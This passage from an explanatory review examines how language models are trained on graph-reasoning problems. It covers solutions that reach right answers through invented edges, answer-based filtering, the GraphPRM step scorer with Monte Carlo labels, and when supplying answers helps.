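*GraphWiz* also includes a solution by its own trained model that reaches the right conclusion through false steps. The question is whether a small directed graph, with edges a→e, a→d, b→c and c→e, appears inside a larger one. The model first correctly lists three edges leaving node 3 of the larger graph. A few sentences later it adds a nonexistent fourth edge, from node 3 to node 7, and builds its match on that edge. The correct answer is still yes, because nodes 2, 0, 1, 6 and 3 can stand for a, b, c, d and e, with all four required edges present.

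The model may have picked up inventing edges from its training data. One of the two worked examples in GPT-4's prompt for this task relies on edges from node 7 to nodes 6 and 5, but the example's graph only has edges from 6 and 5 to 7. The example's answer of "yes" is still correct, so the prompt showed GPT-4 how to reach a correct answer by inventing edges.

Researchers still use this kind of filter. In *From Chains to Graphs*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write its reasoning on each of about 10,000 logic questions as a graph of steps, and kept only the graphs that led to the right answer. They write that this leaves only "logically consistent and factually grounded" examples, but they acknowledge elsewhere that flawed reasoning sometimes gives a right answer, so the filter didn't establish that the steps were consistent. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised a 70-billion-parameter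 Llama model's average on five benchmarks from 43.3% to 61.0%.

Solutions that pass the filter can also make a student less accurate. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 up to ten tries at each question, kept the first solution with a right answer, and fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on the results. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include a right one 99.9% of the time. Compared with training on answers alone, training on these solutions raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets tested.

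Zhu and colleagues then replaced the steps with meaningless markers of the same length, and the harm disappeared, so the content of the steps had caused it. In a sample of 100 questions that only the student trained with steps got wrong, 75 of its explanations were illogical or irrelevant, and 23 just restated the question.

### Scoring every step

One fix is to take the steps from a graph algorithm, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Every step is then correct, provided that an algorithm exists and rewording it introduces no errors. Another fix is to let a model write the steps and train a second model to score each one. *Rewarding Graph Reasoning Process makes LLMs more Generalized Reasoners* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scorer, GraphPRM, built from a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model.

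GraphPRM learned from 118,189 solutions with 394,165 labelled steps. About two thirds of the solutions come from graph algorithms. For these, a program runs the algorithm and describes each operation in words, which gives correct steps. It creates incorrect steps by inserting errors, such as an extra edge, a wrong formula or a false claim that the graph is directed. Another model then rewords the text to sound less mechanical.

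The remaining solutions come from a language model, and their labels come from a procedure called Monte Carlo estimation. The procedure labels a step by cutting the solution off after that step and having a model finish the problem several times. If at least one attempt gets the right answer, the step counts as correct. If none does, the procedure assumes the solution already contains an error and searches the earlier steps to find it.

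These labels have the same weakness as the answer filter. If a model makes four random guesses after a false step in a yes-or-no problem, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be right and the false step will count as correct. A true step can also count as incorrect if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

Peng and colleagues used the scores to choose pairs of solutions, one better and one worse, and trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the better one. They compared this with pairs chosen by final answer alone:

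| Training | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.6% | 53.6% |
| Pairs chosen by final answer | 35.5% | 55.8% |
| Pairs chosen with step scores | 43.0% | 58.5% |

Step scores clearly helped more than final answers, but the pairs also differed in other ways. GraphPRM chose among possible continuations after every step of the better solutions, whereas the answer-only pairs were picked at random. Pairs chosen mainly by final answer can also work well. In the GraphWiz project, training the larger Llama 2 model to prefer the longest solution with a right answer over a similar one with a wrong answer raised its average from 57.4% to 63.9%.

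The biggest gain in the table, 19 points, comes from fine-tuning on worked solutions before any preference training. If most of these solutions came from running algorithms, as most of the dataset did, then this simpler method improved accuracy more than scoring steps did. GraphPRM is more widely useful, though, because it also helped a small model choose among its solutions to mathematics problems, which no graph algorithm could have written.

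All these gains are in final-answer accuracy, and GraphPRM can still give a false step a high score, as one solution in Peng and colleagues' paper shows. The problem is to list every node with an edge leading to node 3, and the solution's final answer, nodes 4 and 1, is correct. But one step states that node 3 is connected to itself, and the graph has no such edge. GraphPRM scored that step 0.898 out of 1.

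Algorithm-based labels, which are made from planted errors, also worked poorly on their own. Choosing continuations step by step with a scorer trained only on these labels gave 36.0% accuracy, slightly below the 37.0% from a majority vote over eight solutions. Accuracy was 39.7% when the scorer was trained only on Monte Carlo labels and 41.6% when it was trained on both kinds. Planted errors may not be similar enough to the mistakes models make.

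### When a supplied answer helps

It is well established that a model can improve by training on explanations of supplied answers, and that training on false steps can raise accuracy, as it did for the mazes and for mathematics problems with altered digits. STaR's gains therefore don't show how many of its explanations were correct, and nobody counted the false ones.

Supplying an answer may help most when the model can almost solve the problem on its own, but this is only a conjecture. It fits GPT-J's results, in which supplied answers helped the model with many everyday questions, where it already did fairly well, but with almost no mathematics problems, where it did badly. It also fits Goncharov and colleagues' results, in which a supplied answer did no harm when the teacher used it to correct its own attempt.

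*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of help. The researchers replaced single steps in a student's solutions with a teacher's and estimated how much more often the student then got the right answer. The benefit was greatest on problems of medium difficulty. The estimated benefit was low on problems the student never solved, but the researchers caution that this doesn't mean a teacher's help has little value there. They didn't supply any final answers, so the result is indirect evidence at best.

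Two results don't fit so well. Zhou and colleagues report their clearest gains on problems where the model struggled most, and GPT-J benefited greatly from supplied answers to sums it could almost never do. The GPT-J result suggests that the benefit depends not only on difficulty but also on how much of the working the answer reveals. If so, an answer of "yes" to a question about connectivity should help very little, while a complete path should help a lot.

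Graph problems would test this well. An experimenter could measure how often a model solves each problem unaided, then give it a yes answer, a path length or a full path, and have a program check every step of the model's explanation. None of the training studies described here did this.
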